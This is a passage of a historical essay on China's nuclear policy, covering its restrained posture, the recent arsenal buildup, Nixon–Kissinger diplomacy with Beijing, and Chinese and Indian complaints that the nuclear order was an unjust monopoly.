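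China has also kept nearly all its warheads in storage, away from its missiles. In peacetime this makes an accidental or unauthorized launch much less likely. It also means China would need time to prepare a large attack, and a rival might see some of the preparations. American and Russian forces, by contrast, keep many warheads on missiles ready to fire.

### Was it caution or weakness?

China might have behaved cautiously because it was too weak to do anything else. Until the early 1980s, none of its missiles could reach Washington or Moscow. The Cultural Revolution (1966–1976) left the army without the expertise to plan for nuclear war. The army did not begin serious work on nuclear strategy until the mid-1980s.

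Weakness explains China's restraint less well over the next few decades. Fravel and Medeiros point out that China had enough bomb material for a larger arsenal and did not build one. From the early 1980s it also had more money and better engineers, but they find that the leaders' old beliefs continued to shape the force. If lack of means had been the only restraint, the arsenal should have grown much faster in those years. The Pentagon estimated that China still had only a little over 200 warheads in 2020, when it was the world's second-largest economy.

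However, the size of an arsenal and the willingness to take risks with it are separate matters. China's leaders could have freely chosen a small force and then behaved cautiously because it was small. Rostow predicted such caution in 1963, writing that China would be careful so as not to lose its few weapons. If he was right, China's restraint before 2020 is weak evidence of how it would behave with a large force that could survive an attack.

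### Zhenbao and Pakistan

The strongest evidence against the view that China was cautious is its attack on a Soviet patrol at Zhenbao Island in March 1969. Less than five years after its first nuclear test, China fired first on the troops of a superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders may have thought that their bomb would limit the Soviet response. If so, they were wrong, because Soviet officials spent the summer hinting at an attack on China's nuclear plants. Zhenbao looks like the kind of miscalculation McNamara had warned of, although the fighting stayed conventional.

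China took comparable risks before and after it had the bomb. Before the test, it fought the United States in Korea, twice shelled the American-backed Nationalists on Jinmen, and went to war with India in 1962. Afterward, it fought the Soviet Union at Zhenbao and in 1979 invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally. These cases are too few to measure a trend, and they do not show that the bomb made China more willing to fight. In both periods, though, China was less averse to risk than its defenders sometimes suggest.

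China's reported help to Pakistan was a different sort of risk, and it may have gone beyond a bomb design. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, later claimed that China had also supplied weapons-grade uranium. India was a rival of both countries, so a Pakistani bomb would give it another nuclear enemy. Most of this help would have come before China joined the NPT in 1992, so it would not have broken that treaty. Deng had told foreign visitors in 1975 that China did not advocate the spread of nuclear weapons but "even more strongly" opposed nuclear monopolies.

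If the reports are true, China helped Pakistan build a nuclear bomb, giving it the kind of help that the Soviet Union had begun to give China but refused to complete. Robert Johnson and the intelligence analysts had concentrated on what China might do with its own weapons, and they were largely right about that. China could have helped Pakistan while keeping its own arsenal small, its warheads in storage and its policy of no first use. But that help would have left a lasting danger in South Asia that China could not control.

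In 1995, during a crisis over Taiwan, China came closest to the blackmail that Americans had feared. A Chinese general reportedly told Chas Freeman, a former American official, that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. Freeman took him to mean that the United States could no longer threaten China with nuclear weapons as it had in the 1950s, not that China would attack first. In 1964, George Rathjens had predicted that a small Chinese force would eventually make Washington hesitate in this way.

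### A promise nobody could check

China's no-first-use pledge did little to reassure its rivals because they had no way to verify it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a missile built for retaliation can also be used to strike first. Only a war could show conclusively whether China would keep the pledge. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, although, according to Fravel and Medeiros, its military planners had come to believe by the 1980s that striking first was advantageous.

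Storing warheads away from missiles could be more convincing than a promise not to strike first, because it makes a surprise attack harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that China's promise is sincere. A China that secretly planned to strike first would probably make the same promise, so hearing it leaves the estimate at 80 percent. Suppose also that a sincere China would store its warheads separately 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 30 percent. A rival who sees that the warheads are in storage should then raise the estimate to 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.06), or about 92 percent.

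In practice, China let no foreigners inspect its storage sites and deliberately revealed little about its force, because a small arsenal is safer if an enemy does not know where it is. This secrecy protected the weapons but made it harder for China to prove that its intentions were peaceful. Soldiers can also put stored warheads on missiles in a crisis, when reassurance matters most, and a future leader could drop the policy.

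The pledge has also become less clear. A conventional attack might destroy some of China's nuclear missiles, and China would then have to decide whether to fire the rest before losing them. The Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, a summary of research by Fiona Cunningham and Fravel, predicted that Beijing would allow "limited ambiguity" about its pledge. The ambiguity could discourage such an attack, but only by making others less sure that China would never use nuclear weapons first.

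### From 200 warheads to 620

China now has about 620 warheads, according to Kristensen and colleagues, and probably the fastest-growing arsenal of any nuclear power. It has built three large fields of missile silos and is adding silos elsewhere. Yeni Şafak's *Asian nuclear powers expand arsenals as China adds warheads* (2026) reports the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's finding that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into the northern fields. China is also completing 30 more launch sites in the east and has been fitting its submarines with a longer-range missile.

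The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues think this is possible but say the forecast seems to assume that the rapid growth of 2019 to 2023 will continue. Growth has recently been slower. The Stockholm institute counted only 20 new warheads in 2025. At that rate China would have about 700 by 2030. To reach 1,000 in four years, it would have to add about 95 a year. Since 2023 the Pentagon has not repeated its forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which would still be less than half the current American stockpile.

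China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads but would need to produce more to build many beyond that. In 2023 it reportedly began operating two large enrichment plants, one at Lanzhou, where it had enriched the uranium for its first bomb. It is also building two reactors that could produce plutonium for weapons, though it insists they are for civilian use. It has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017.

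Most of the warheads still seem to be in storage. The survey's table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, suggests that about 34 may be on launchers, partly because American officials say privately that submarines on patrol might carry armed missiles. The survey calls this figure very uncertain. Some analysts believe that part of the force could now launch on warning, before enemy warheads arrive. President Xi Jinping has purged senior officers of the Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him less likely to hand warheads over to the military in normal times.

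In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test with an explosive yield on 22 June 2020. He also said China had been preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, far smaller than the 1964 explosion. The United States had previously raised concerns about activity at Lop Nur but had not accused China so directly. China's ambassador called the charge "completely groundless". In 1996, after its 45th and last acknowledged test, China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions.

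The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* quotes Beijing as saying that it "never has and never will" join a nuclear arms race. Beijing complains that the Pentagon exaggerates, but it has not denied building the three silo fields and has barely acknowledged them.

### Why is China building more?

The explanation that best fits China's earlier policy is that China no longer trusted a small force to survive an attack. American missiles and conventional weapons had become more accurate, and the United States had deployed missile defenses after leaving the ABM Treaty. If an American first strike destroyed nine-tenths of China's warheads, a force of 20 would have two left and a force of 400 would have 40. If each of the 44 American interceptors had the 70 percent chance of success used in the Sentinel model, they would almost certainly stop both warheads from the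 smaller force, but about 11 from the larger force would get through.

China's new silos are easy to find, but they can still help protect its missiles, because an attacker who cannot tell which silos hold armed missiles has to aim at all of them. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* lists 320 launchers for the DF-31B, the missile intended for the new silo fields, and only about 150 warheads for them so far.

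This explanation has weaknesses too. In 2015 Cunningham and Fravel knew that Chinese analysts worried about American missile defenses and other advances, yet predicted that China would expand its force only modestly. American interceptors had been in place for years before the rapid growth began, and Trump did not order Golden Dome until January 2025, when China already had about 600 warheads. Chinese planners may have been preparing for future defenses, or they may have wanted more than an arsenal that could survive an attack.

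Taiwan could be one reason for China to want a larger arsenal. If China attacked the island, having more weapons might make an American president less willing to intervene or to threaten nuclear use. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China was probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, and that two of its accurate regional missiles would be suitable for delivering them. Such weapons are more useful for a limited nuclear war in Asia than for retaliation against American cities. But the Pentagon's evidence is not public, and a country might also want small weapons to answer a small nuclear attack without starting a much larger war.

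Others emphasize status. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, describes a Chinese leadership that wants recognition as an equal superpower, distrusts American calls for arms control, and has noticed how Washington treats enemies that lack the bomb. Mao said in 1958 that without the bomb, others would say "you don't count". Status helps explain why China showed off new missiles at its September 2025 parade, but not why the government says so little about its silos.

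Survivability probably explains most of the buildup, since a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would want hundreds of silos and better submarines. The reported interest in low-yield weapons fits the Taiwan motive better. China could also have all three motives at once, and outsiders have no Chinese documents from these years like the ones Fravel and Medeiros used to study Mao and Deng.

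Even a force built only for retaliation could be dangerous. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) warned that China's efforts to preserve its deterrent without an arms race could raise the risk of nuclear use in a crisis with the United States. It found that China considered such use much less likely than the United States did.

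## How was China accommodated without a treaty?

The United States and China have never signed an agreement limiting each other's nuclear weapons. But between 1969 and 1973 they went from stiff meetings between ambassadors to summit talks, and American officials began giving the Chinese secret intelligence about Soviet forces. Nixon improved relations with both Beijing and Moscow and used the hostility between them as leverage, a policy called triangular diplomacy. This policy gave China regular contact with Washington but left it outside every arrangement the superpowers had made to manage nuclear danger.

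### Messages through Pakistan and Romania

In early August 1969, on a trip through Asia and Romania, Nixon asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, to pass a friendly message to Beijing. He also tried to reach the Chinese through Romania, another country on good terms with them. He and Kissinger wanted to limit the State Department's role.

Pakistan's Air Marshal Nur Khan, who had just seen Premier Zhou Enlai, told Kissinger that Zhou feared a Soviet "preemptive attack" and was ready to answer it with a war that would "know no boundaries". Two weeks later Allen Whiting advised Kissinger that the Soviet threat gave Beijing a reason to talk. Whiting's view soon gained support from a State Department cable of 25 August, which Burr published. It noted that Chinese feelers to Washington often came with new and more urgent worries about a Soviet attack.

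Some Chinese leaders had a similar idea. Mao had asked four marshals to study relations among China, the United States and the Soviet Union. Drawing on the historian Chen Jian, Burr (2002) reports that two of them, Chen Yi and Ye Jianying, proposed playing "the card of the United States" against Moscow.

The first exchange was small. That autumn Nixon withdrew the American destroyers that patrolled the Taiwan Strait, and Kissinger told the Chinese about the withdrawal through Pakistan. In December China released two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters, and Pakistan's ambassador told Kissinger that this was Beijing's reply.

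The ambassadors' talks in Warsaw were about to resume, and Nixon had to decide whether to keep briefing the Soviets on them, as Johnson had done. On 12 December Kissinger told Secretary of State Rogers that "under no circumstances" should anyone inform Dobrynin, and that if Dobrynin asked, American officials should respond with "nonchalance". Another memorandum in *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East* links the Warsaw talks to SALT, which had just begun. Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets had tried to impress Beijing with the prospect of a superpower deal at China's expense, and that the Chinese had responded by reopening the Warsaw channel. If he was right, arms talks that excluded China helped push it toward Washington.

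The American invasion of Cambodia in 1970 interrupted these contacts. Nixon tried again that autumn through Yahya, the Romanians and Jean Sainteny, a friend of Kissinger's who knew people at the Chinese embassy in Paris. Zhou sent a message through Yahya's channel in December, and on 27 April 1971 the Pakistani ambassador delivered another, which opened the way for a visit.

### The visits and the UN seat

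Kissinger arrived secretly in Beijing on 9 July 1971 and stayed for two days. Zhou told him that Taiwan was "the only question between us two". Burr finds Taiwan discussed on about nine of the 46 pages of the American record, although Kissinger later wrote that it came up only briefly in their first session. Kissinger said that Washington did not support Taiwanese independence or a "two Chinas" solution, and promised to withdraw two-thirds of the American forces on the island once the Vietnam War ended. Zhou then called the prospect of diplomatic relations "hopeful". The United States had kept nuclear weapons on Taiwan since the 1958 crisis, so a withdrawal could also reduce the nuclear threat to the mainland.

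The next day Kissinger sounded out Zhou on a United Nations plan under which a simple majority could admit the People's Republic, but expelling the Nationalists would take two-thirds of the votes. According to the State Department record, Zhou said that China could not agree to this and was in no hurry.

Nixon let his ambassador to the UN, George H. W. Bush, fight to save Taiwan's seat, but he did not let the fight delay his opening to Beijing. Bush asked him to reschedule Kissinger's second trip, which would coincide with the debate. *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002) recounts that Nixon told Bush to "fight hard" but did not change the trip's date. On 25 October 1971, while Kissinger was on his way home from Beijing, the General Assembly admitted the People's Republic and expelled the Nationalists. The five permanent members of the Security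 Council were now the five countries the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

At the end of Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, the two governments issued the Shanghai Communiqué. Kissinger and Zhou had worked on it the previous October, through seven drafts and nearly ten hours of discussion. Kissinger had wanted to stress agreement, but Zhou insisted on stating their differences openly. They agreed, however, that neither country should seek "hegemony", or domination, in Asia and the Pacific, and that both would oppose anyone else who did. This pledge was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union.

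Nixon went further in private. He told Zhou that the United States "would oppose any attempt by the Soviet Union" to take aggressive action against China. The National Security Archive, which published the full conversation, points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger knew how to keep this promise. Kissinger's staff had studied the question earlier and come up with a UN resolution. China had only this general promise, while Japan had a defense treaty and repeated presidential assurances of nuclear protection.

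### "They are trying to lasso us"

On 15 June 1971, shortly before Kissinger's secret trip, the Soviet Union proposed a conference of the five nuclear powers on nuclear disarmament. The conference would have brought China into arms talks with the other four for the first time. Zhou told Kissinger on 10 July that China completely disapproved, saying "They are trying to lasso us." He reminded Kissinger that China had not joined the 1963 test ban or any later treaty of the kind, and said China tested only as much as necessary.

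The Chinese government published its reasons in a statement of 30 July, which Peking Review (1971) printed in full. It argued that nuclear war threatened every country, so a few nuclear powers had no right to settle the matter among themselves. It said their earlier agreements had not slowed the arms race, and it did not think including more nuclear powers would help. China's own weapons were "still in the experimental stage", and it did not yet consider itself a nuclear power. It repeated its 1964 call for a summit of all countries. It also called on the United States and the Soviet Union to pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and to bring home the nuclear weapons they kept abroad.

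Other governments shared some of these objections. CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1971) reported in mid-July that countries without the bomb were cool to the Soviet idea. The Soviets then turned to the idea of a world disarmament conference, which seemed to meet the Chinese complaint. The Press' *Arms talks call* (1971) reported in September that Moscow would soon formally propose one.

China also opposed the Soviet proposal. In November, within weeks of taking its UN seat, it joined the United States in trying to postpone it, according to a news report on Papers Past. The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, called this "a duet of negativism". China's delegate accused both superpowers of blocking disarmament by refusing to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

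The principle that all countries should take part cannot fully explain China's position, since China also resisted a conference open to all. China's military weakness was probably more important. Any limit set in 1971 would have applied to a Chinese force that could not yet reach Moscow or Washington, and might have frozen the superpowers' enormous lead. At a meeting of five, China would also have faced the Soviet Union, its main enemy, along with the United States and two American allies.

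Kissinger did not try to change Zhou's mind. He said that pressure from other countries might make Washington accept the conference in principle, but that Washington would then spend "a lot of time on preparations". He also promised that the United States would not join efforts to "lasso" China. Washington was willing to stall the one proposal that would have widened nuclear talks to include China, although China would almost certainly have stayed away anyway.

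### Intelligence instead of arms control

At the same meeting Kissinger offered to tell Zhou anything he wanted to know about SALT. He also said that no American government was likely to join Moscow and Tokyo in dividing up China, a danger Zhou had given as a reason for digging air-raid shelters. Kissinger himself brought up news reports that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had suggested Japan should look to its own nuclear weapons. He told Zhou that if Laird had said this, it was against White House policy.

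Kissinger gave China further briefings through Huang Zhen, its ambassador in Paris. On 16 August 1971 he described the coming US–Soviet agreement on accidental nuclear war and said Washington would accept a similar one with China. According to USC U.S.-China Institute's *Henry Kissinger and Huang Zhen, "Meeting in Paris," August 16, 1971*, he left it to the Chinese to raise the matter. Such an agreement would have given the two countries some rules for a false alarm or an unexplained launch, but no agreement followed.

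The next day Dobrynin asked Kissinger whether he was giving China intelligence about Soviet forces. Kissinger replied that he would never do anything so "amateurish". In December, however, he offered China's UN ambassador an intelligence briefing on Soviet forces.

Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, repeated the offer to Zhou in January 1972. He added that China's "viability" was an American national interest, which offended Zhou. According to Burr and colleagues, Zhou told him that a country that relied on "external forces" to stay independent would become a "protectorate or colony".

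The Chinese accepted the intelligence anyway. On the morning of 23 February, during Nixon's visit, Kissinger described the Soviet divisions, aircraft, missiles and air defenses facing China, and gave the yields of the warheads on short-range missiles. He said that nobody else in the American government knew about the briefing, not even the intelligence officers who had prepared the material. Marshal Ye Jianying, who in 1969 had recommended using the United States as leverage against the Soviet Union, called the information "very useful" and an "important indication" that Washington wanted better relations. Kissinger then reviewed SALT and other negotiations with Moscow, so that the Chinese would not suspect the superpowers of colluding against them.

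These briefings helped China plan its defenses and gave it some evidence that Washington was not working with Moscow. But Kissinger and Haig played up the Soviet threat in them to give Beijing more reason to stay close to Washington, so the Chinese had grounds for caution about what they heard.

In November 1973 Kissinger proposed a "hotline" that would carry warnings of Soviet missile launches from American satellites to Beijing within minutes. He also said that the United States could supply equipment in a prolonged war, according to documents at the National Security Archive. China had no early-warning system, but accepting the offer would have meant relying on the United States for warning of an attack. The Chinese did not respond, according to Burr, as reported in Songramer Notebook's *Kissinger Offered China Aid in 1971*. They had been willing to listen to briefings because doing so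 did not commit them to anything.

### Why Zhou distrusted the 1973 agreement

In June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Alpha History's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973)* notes that it contained few specifics. Both governments promised not to threaten or use force in ways that would endanger peace. Article IV required them to consult urgently if a crisis seemed likely to lead to nuclear war, including a crisis between one of them and another country.

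That other country could easily be China. If fighting broke out again on the Soviet border, Washington and Moscow would have to consult each other, but the agreement gave Beijing no part in the discussion. The Chinese had known about the Soviet draft since 1972 and opposed it. In late May 1973 they called it an attempt to set up "U.S.-Soviet nuclear hegemony", according to the State Department.

Kissinger answered that if the United States wanted to dominate the world with Moscow, it did not need an agreement: "We have many offers." He suggested that Washington and Beijing promise to consult each other before any negotiation that could affect the other. China turned this down on 14 June, saying that such a declaration added nothing in principle to the Shanghai Communiqué and would give Moscow a pretext to promote its own bilateral agreements.

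Nixon then made the promise alone, in a letter to Zhou dated 19 June and printed in *Political Turmoil in the United States, June 1973–September 1974*, a volume of diplomatic records. He said that Washington would discuss any Article IV consultation affecting China with Beijing beforehand, and would never join Moscow in acting under the agreement in a dispute to which China was a party. He also argued that the agreement helped China, because any Soviet use of force would now violate it and give the United States a legal basis to resist.

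Zhou was not persuaded. On 25 June he told David Bruce, the head of the new American liaison office in Beijing, that the agreement was a "mere statement" that would give people a false sense of security. Moscow had offered China a non-aggression treaty that month, although the two countries' 1950 alliance still had seven years to run. Zhou asked why a new treaty was necessary if the old one was reliable. He thought even a treaty was useless without good faith.

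Zhou also distrusted the Americans. He said Mao had predicted that if the Soviets invaded China, Washington would first supply them and then attack them from behind once they were exhausted. Kissinger called the first part absurd but admitted that the second "might be true". In 1969 some of his staff had seen advantages in a Sino-Soviet war, so Zhou's suspicion had some basis.

Kissinger tried to turn the agreement to China's advantage. On 6 July he told Huang Zhen, the head of China's liaison office in Washington, that he had used it at a press conference to say that an attack on China would threaten world peace. Without the agreement, he said, Congress would have been in an uproar. He asked Huang not to "attack the Agreement too much". He also reported that Brezhnev had told Nixon on 23 June that it would be intolerable for China to have as much nuclear strength in fifteen years as the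 Soviets already had. Brezhnev had formally proposed that the superpowers cooperate on this and exchange information about China's nuclear program. Kissinger said the Americans had refused to exchange military information.

Kissinger had good reason to make Brezhnev sound threatening to a Chinese diplomat, but his account is easier to believe because the proposal resembles the clause against "provocative attack" that Soviet negotiators had offered in 1970. If the account is accurate, the Chinese were right that Moscow wanted to use its dealings with Washington against them, but wrong to think Washington had agreed.

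### How much did the bomb matter?

According to Burr, Nixon was interested in China because he wanted to contain a potential nuclear threat and because he saw a chance to put pressure on Moscow. The first reason suggests that the bomb forced a new approach. A poor, isolated China without nuclear weapons was easier to ignore than one that would eventually be able to destroy American cities. In 1965 the Gilpatric Committee had already linked controlling nuclear weapons to bringing China into international society.

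The timing does not fit this explanation well. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but Washington changed its policy only in 1969. According to the Nautilus Institute, American officials judged even in 1973 that China did "not yet" pose a strategic nuclear threat to the United States. Kissinger and Zhou also showed little urgency about the bomb in July 1971, when arms control was the sixth of seven subjects on the agenda and they spent far more time on Taiwan and Indochina. This is weaker evidence, since Kissinger would hardly have opened his first visit by telling Zhou that Americans feared Chinese missiles.

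The Sino-Soviet split explains the Chinese side better. *Mao Tse-tung and the Sino-Soviet Dispute*, a briefing paper at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, identifies fear of a Russian invasion as a major motive for China's opening to the United States. The two governments had been quarreling for a decade, but the border fighting of 1969 made the danger much more immediate.

Vietnam helps explain why the United States sought an accommodation with China. Nixon wanted to get out of the war, and Kissinger told Zhou that ending it quickly would ease all the other problems between the two countries. Zhou offered little help, telling the Americans to negotiate with the Vietnamese and saying that China would keep supporting its allies until the war ended.

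The bomb still contributed, because Soviet officials had threatened China's nuclear plants in 1969 and Chinese fear of Moscow was partly fear of such an attack. It also gave Washington a long-term reason not to leave China isolated. But Nixon would have wanted help with Vietnam and leverage over Moscow even if China had never built a bomb. The bomb probably made some accommodation likely eventually, while the Soviet threat and the Vietnam War determined its timing.

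### What held it together

China gained a seat at the United Nations and a direct line of communication with the White House. It also had less reason to fear an American attack. Kissinger suggested to Zhou that the troops guarding against such an attack would be more useful elsewhere, though Zhou said he still needed them in place because of Taiwan. Washington could now ask Chinese leaders what they intended instead of guessing from their speeches.

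None of this limited the size of either country's arsenal or let either inspect the other's weapons. The two governments had no agreed procedure for a nuclear false alarm. Most of the nuclear reassurance came as secret promises from Nixon and Kissinger, which a later president could have dropped without breaking a treaty. The Americans described their negotiations and Soviet deployments to the Chinese, who revealed almost nothing about their own weapons.

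The two countries' common interest in resisting Moscow made up for some of this. In November 1973 they extended their opposition to hegemony from Asia and the Pacific to the whole world, as Scowcroft (1973) informed Nixon. But relations did not keep improving. Nixon resigned in August 1974, and his successor, Gerald Ford, could not break with Taiwan without angering the Republican right. By October 1975 relations had worsened, and the Chinese refused Kissinger's offer of another special briefing. The two countries did not establish full diplomatic relations until 1979.

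The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, a few months before China joined the NPT, and Washington and Beijing no longer had a common enemy to make them set aside their differences over Taiwan. In 1971 and 1972 Zhou had complained to the Americans about Peng Ming-min, a Taiwanese independence leader who had escaped from the island and found a post at an American university. Peng later returned to Taiwan and ran for president in 1996. China responded to the campaign with a large naval demonstration and missile launches.

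## Was the nuclear order an unjust monopoly?

China attacked the superpowers' nuclear agreements as a monopoly long before it joined the NPT in 1992. India made a similar complaint and never joined. Both were right that the rules favored countries that already had the bomb, and the nuclear powers have a poor record of keeping their promise to disarm. But China and India also concluded that a country outside the monopoly was entitled to build its own bomb, and unequal rules alone do not justify that. China objected when India reached the same conclusion.

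### A fraud and a world conference

On 31 July 1963, six days after negotiators initialed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Chinese government called it "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", as *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965) recounts. The treaty left underground tests legal, so the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could keep improving their weapons. Foreign Minister Chen Yi told Pakistan's ambassador in August that this would create a mainly American and Soviet monopoly. He said, "China cannot sign it because this treaty is targeted against us", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963).

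The State Department dismissed China's charge of collusion as propaganda, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. But China was right about the American aim, because Kennedy had wanted the test ban mainly to stop or delay a Chinese bomb.

China's alternative was to abolish nuclear weapons. On 2 August Premier Zhou Enlai sent the plan to the world's governments in a letter that Peking Review (1963) printed. Every country would promise not to use, make, test, stockpile, import or export nuclear weapons, and would destroy those it had, along with the missiles and aircraft that carried them. As first steps, governments would close military bases abroad, bring home any nuclear weapons kept there, end all tests and set up nuclear-free zones. A conference of all heads of government would discuss the details.

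The proposal treated every country alike, but it named no inspectors and set no dates. One of its "first" steps was a nuclear-free zone that included the United States and the Soviet Union. Both would have had to remove nuclear weapons from their own territory near the start, which neither was going to do.

An Indian foreign ministry official thought this was deliberate. *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (Sinha, 1964) argued that Beijing wanted a popular justification for its own bomb once other countries had turned the plan down, and noted that China gave its proposals for nuclear-free zones little publicity at home. India was inclined to think the worst of Beijing after their 1962 war. But Chen Yi had told Japanese journalists in October 1963 that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power", which is not an argument for abolishing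 them.

### The same premises, a year later

When China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964, its government repeated that the test ban was a fraud protecting three countries' monopoly. It added that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing. In 1963 the Chinese had used these points to argue that everyone should disarm. Now they used them to defend a Chinese bomb. The argument went roughly like this:

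1. Every country has a right to defend itself.
2. The United States threatens China with nuclear weapons.
3. The nuclear powers refuse to give up their weapons.
4. China may therefore build its own until they do.

The case for the bomb rests on self-defense, not on the unfairness of the test ban. That unfairness explains why China felt free to ignore the treaty.

The Chinese government also predicted that the chances of abolishing nuclear weapons would improve once the nuclear powers' opponents had them too. It said the nuclear powers were "very haughty" because others lacked the bomb. Yet on 22 November 1964 the *People's Daily* announced that China would not join even a treaty that also banned underground tests, although China had included an end to all tests among its own proposed first steps sixteen months earlier. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete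 Prohibition and Total Destruction*, a later official summary of the two statements, leaves out the word "fraud".

### Bhabha and Trivedi

On the day Zhou sent his letter, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission, wrote secretly to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru about the coming Chinese test (Bhabha 1963, *Letter, Homi Bhabhi to Jawaharlal Nehru*). He expected the test to have no military significance, because the United States would respond strongly if China used a bomb against a neighbor. He worried more about the political effect, and quoted Edgar Snow's view that a Chinese bomb would end "the white man's monopoly of the Terror".

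Bhabha advised Nehru to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty and did not complain that it was unfair. He recommended declaring that India would reconsider if a neighbor tested, and he said India should be able to follow a Chinese test with its own within a few months. He thought that by 1967 or 1968 China might have enough weapons to make the United States hesitate to defend India, and that India would then need a small deterrent.

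Indian diplomats made the fairness argument in public. V. C. Trivedi represented India at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva. According to IDSA's *NPT@50*, in March 1964, seven months before the Chinese test, Trivedi called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. India wanted the treaty to limit the nuclear powers too. Its position was that every country should stop making more weapons. In a 1967 speech in the ENDC records, Trivedi said this was not a demand for disarmament, which would mean reducing existing arsenals. He also denied that India wanted compensation for giving up the bomb.

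India's demand was much smaller than China's, because the superpowers could have kept every warhead they had. It would also have stopped Chinese production if China had joined, so it suited India's security as well as its principles.

In private, Indian officials talked more about China. L. K. Jha, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, wrote in March 1967 that the main argument for an Indian bomb was "the Chinese threat". His successor, P. N. Haksar, wanted a nuclear stand-off with China "as soon as possible", according to *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* in The National Interest. In April 1968, as India prepared to oppose the NPT at the United Nations, senior civil servants settled the "mode of presentation of our objection" and considered how it should treat the Chinese threat. Husain recorded their decisions in a top-secret note, *Non-Proliferation Treaty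 and Brief Answers* (1968).

The fairness argument was partly sincere, though. India had called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, ten years before China had a bomb. The Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves* describes how some Indian diplomats still opposed building an Indian bomb after the Chinese test. In a 1966 UN General Assembly debate, a delegate praised India for renouncing the manufacture of nuclear weapons "for all time".

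In May 1974, India set off a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran and called it a peaceful explosion. American diplomats had argued since August 1966 that countries without the bomb should give up peaceful explosions too, because a device that can move earth can also destroy a city. India had not signed the NPT, so it broke no treaty obligation.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India did not test again for 24 years. In that time, two agreements made its leaders feel that they had fewer options. The NPT's original term was 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A year later most governments endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which India rejected. India carried out five underground tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed with its own on 28 and 30 May.

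Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He argued that the 1995 extension had made five countries' arsenals legitimate forever, and that India could have lived with an untested ability to build weapons as long as the world had not formally accepted anyone's. Singh also pointed out that most countries either had nuclear weapons or sheltered under an ally's. The American umbrella covered South Korea, Japan and Australasia, and four nuclear powers protected the region "from Vancouver to Vladivostok". Only Africa and southern Asia were left out, and India had nuclear-armed China on one side and Pakistan on the other. Singh asked why deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West.

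Singh also objected to the clause that kept the test ban treaty from taking effect until 44 named countries, including India, had joined. He said that China had insisted on this clause, and he called it coercive and a violation of the rule that a treaty cannot impose duties on a country that rejects it. This complaint is weak, because the clause gave India no legal duties and let it block the treaty for everyone else. A participant in a discussion in Outlook India's *The Pralay Mythology* said that India had had "no intention of going along" with the ban anyway.

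Indian critics thought Singh's appeal to equality came after the fact. On the day of the first tests, Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton to explain them. An article on South Asia Citizens Wire pointed out that the letter mentioned only the threat from China and Pakistan, not an unequal nuclear order. An article in Himal argued that India was safer than it had been ten years earlier because its relations with China had improved. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* gives two motives: a new consensus that India needed the bomb for its security and a widespread public "thirst for international recognition".

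Vajpayee may have chosen the reason an American president was most likely to accept. Strobe Talbott, the American diplomat who negotiated with Singh after the tests, took the complaint about equality seriously. In a book chapter published by Brookings (2016), he traced the tests to "long-festering differences" over the rules.

China and India claimed that the rules were unequal, that the nuclear powers had broken their promise to disarm, and that a country left out was therefore entitled to arm itself. Someone could accept the first two claims and still reject the third.

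### Are the rules unequal?

The NPT is openly unequal, because it allows only the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep such weapons. This cut-off date included China and excluded India, which first tested in 1974, but it was no evidence that China could handle a bomb more safely. The rule in effect rewarded countries for testing early.

Defenders of the treaty reply that most countries accepted it willingly. The treaty now has 191 members, and a country that gives up the bomb gets the same promise from most of its neighbors. In the 1966 debate, the delegate who praised India estimated that ten to fifteen countries could build nuclear weapons without much difficulty. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) observes that the world has far fewer nuclear-armed countries than analysts of the 1960s feared.

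This is a good reason for members to keep their word. It does not oblige India, which never gave its consent. The members also joined on certain conditions, including that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament.

### The promise in Article VI

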